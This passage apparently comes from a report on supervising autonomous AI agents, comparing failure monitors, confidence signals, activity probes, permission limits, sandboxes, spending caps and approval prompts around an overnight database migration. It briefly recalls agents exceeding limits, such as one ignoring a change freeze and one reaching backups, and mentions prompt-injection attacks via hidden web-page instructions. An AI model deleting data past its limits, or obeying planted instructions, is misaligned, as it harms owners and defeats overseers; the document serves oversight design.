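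Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when the comparison was limited to runs of the same task by the same model. Stopping runs early made better use of a fixed computing budget only when the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. Early warnings therefore help least with random behaviour, because they fail to detect variation between runs of the same task.

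The scores for task difficulty are still encouraging for feedforward control. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that scored 0.841 on software tasks using only information available before the agent started. Such a forecast gives an administrator more lead time than any warning during the run, so they could schedule a difficult move for a weekday when colleagues are around.

Agents' own stated confidence shows a similar pattern. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models report their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Discrimination averaged no more than 0.60 halfway through a task and less than 0.70 nine tenths of the way through, but reached 0.85 at the end. The next table applies these figures to an eight-hour job that starts at midnight. It assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, and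 that the administrator accepts false alarms on 10 per cent of successful runs.

| Time | Discrimination | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 7:12 | 0.70 | 29% |
| 8:00, job finished | 0.85 | 57% |

At four o'clock, the administrator would miss more than 80% of failures. By the time the warnings become useful, the agent may have deleted most of the old tables.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to agents changing direction. On one set of web questions, agents did so at least once in 87 per cent of runs. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four searches, then finished at 95 after it found a promising name. Its early confidence concerned searches it later gave up. The researchers recommend waiting for the final confidence and restarting the task if it is low. That suits a research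 question, which an agent can try again, but not an action that has already changed a live database.

Monitors with access to a model's internal activity may do better. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report that simple probes of this activity predict failure from the first round of interaction. Their system aims to let through a chosen share of the runs that would succeed. If that share is 90 per cent, it may stop up to a tenth of good runs. A probe doesn't need a readable plan, so it could help with opaque agents. But after one round there is little for it to measure except the effect of the task itself, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early probes, too, were weak at telling successful runs from failed ones on the same task. Companies that rent a model also usually can't see its internal activity.

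### Fixed limits on what an agent can do

Unlike forecasts, fixed limits rule out some of the agent's possible effects without showing the supervisor what it will do. In Ashby's terms they are constraints, and they hold whether the agent's behaviour is random, opaque or novel.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes permission settings, which determine whether the agent has to ask before an action, from a sandbox, which determines what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic adds that a rule forbidding an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex starts with no network access, and on a user's computer the operating system typically confines it to the current project. Users of Magentic-UI can list the websites it may visit, and it has to ask before visiting any others.

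Limits on what an agent can access or change are usually more dependable than limits on particular commands. If an administrator forbids the command that deletes a table, the agent may still empty the table with another command. Both commands fail if the agent's account has no permission to change the table. Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes was weaker than either kind of limit because it was only an instruction.

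Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with 24 attacks, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded against the default settings. The team wrote this small set of attacks itself, so the result doesn't show that the limits would stop an attack the team hadn't thought of.

A limit can also restore lead time. Suppose the database lets the agent delete only one table every ten minutes. An administrator who needs 16 minutes to notice a problem, decide and send a stop command will lose at most two tables instead of all 200. But deleting all 200 intentionally would take more than 33 hours. A better version lets the agent mark tables for deletion and has the database remove them a day later. Its only drawback is that the marked tables take up disk space for another day.

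A spending cap lets a supervisor know the largest possible bill in advance, but the right cap depends on how much the agent's costs vary. If a run costs £40 on average with a standard deviation of £20, and costs follow a bell curve, a £60 cap will cut off about 16 per cent of runs. If the standard deviation is £5, the same cap will almost never stop one. The supervisor of an erratic agent therefore needs to either set a higher cap or accept some unfinished jobs.

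Asking for approval at risky moments is a softer kind of limit. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action that is always irreversible, runs those that never are automatically, and has an AI judge decide whether to ask about the rest. Half of the 12 people in the study thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, although several wanted to approve payments. Too many requests can also lead people to approve without reading, as with the testers who let most of the dangerous commands through.

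Limits fail when nobody foresees the effect that needs limiting. For example, PocketOS's agent could reach the backups as well as the database. An agent can also do harm within its limits, since any agent allowed to write customer records can write wrong phone numbers. Limits make the worst possible outcome less severe, but the supervisor still has to predict what the agent will do within them.

### Rules and judgement in a model's design

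Developers can also make a model more predictable by training it to follow rules. Anthropic discusses this choice in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. The company acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent and predictable in advance, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can lead to bad results. Anthropic generally prefers to develop good judgement in its models, and accepts that this makes them somewhat less predictable. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

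OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then those from the user. Some rules are fixed, while many others are defaults that developers or users can change. When instructions conflict, a supervisor can often predict which one the model will follow. But the model still has to judge what an instruction means and what to do when there is none. OpenAI also wants its models, when they work autonomously, to agree on a scope with the user, including which side effects are acceptable and when to pause.

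The two companies therefore differ less than the contrast between rules and judgement suggests. Both use firm rules where an error would be terrible and leave most everyday decisions to the model, including most of the decisions in an overnight database move.

Suppose the disk fills up at three o'clock. An agent with the rule "never delete data without a checked backup" will stop if it has no backup, and the administrator can foresee this before going to bed. The database will then not be ready at eight, even if only a folder of temporary files was in the way. An agent that uses its judgement might delete those files and finish on time, but it might also misjudge which files are temporary. The rule is the better choice when the data is irreplaceable and a late start is merely annoying.

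A trained rule helps in a new situation if it clearly applies, and it lets the supervisor form an expectation of what the agent will do even when the agent's reasoning is hidden. But training only makes obedience likely, so a supervisor who relies on the rule is still predicting that the agent will follow it.

### Screens for planning and for reacting

A supervisor may have time to plan calmly in the evening but only five minutes to deal with a full disk at three in the morning. In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett argue that one screen can't serve both situations well. They propose a system for airline managers whose three settings are based on Hollnagel's control modes.

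In the strategic setting, the manager has time to generate several new schedules and compare them on measures such as passenger delays and cost. The tactical setting guides the manager through a standard procedure, checks the result and warns when the procedure no longer applies. The opportunistic setting highlights the flight with the most serious problems and lets the manager delay or cancel it with one click. There is no setting for scrambled control, because the opportunistic mode was considered the lowest that such a system could support.

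A database administrator could use the same arrangement. In the evening, one screen would show the agent's plan, the results of a rehearsal, and the times when other teams need the old tables. During routine checks, a second screen would compare progress with the plan and flag the first departure from it. In an emergency, a third would show only what the agent is about to change, what the administrator can still undo, and a button to pause the run.

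The strategic screen can reveal an opaque plan, and the emergency screen helps the administrator respond faster to a surprise, but none of these screens makes an agent less random. A novel plan is still hard to understand on any of them, though a pause gives the administrator time to study it.

Feigh and Pritchett hadn't found an outward sign that would let software detect a person's control mode, so they planned to let managers switch settings themselves. They outlined an experiment with airline managers to find out whether matching the screen to the mode improves performance and reduces workload. If the choice is left to the user, an administrator woken by an alarm at three in the morning may spend the first minutes reading the planning screen, so the pause button should probably be in the same place on all three screens.
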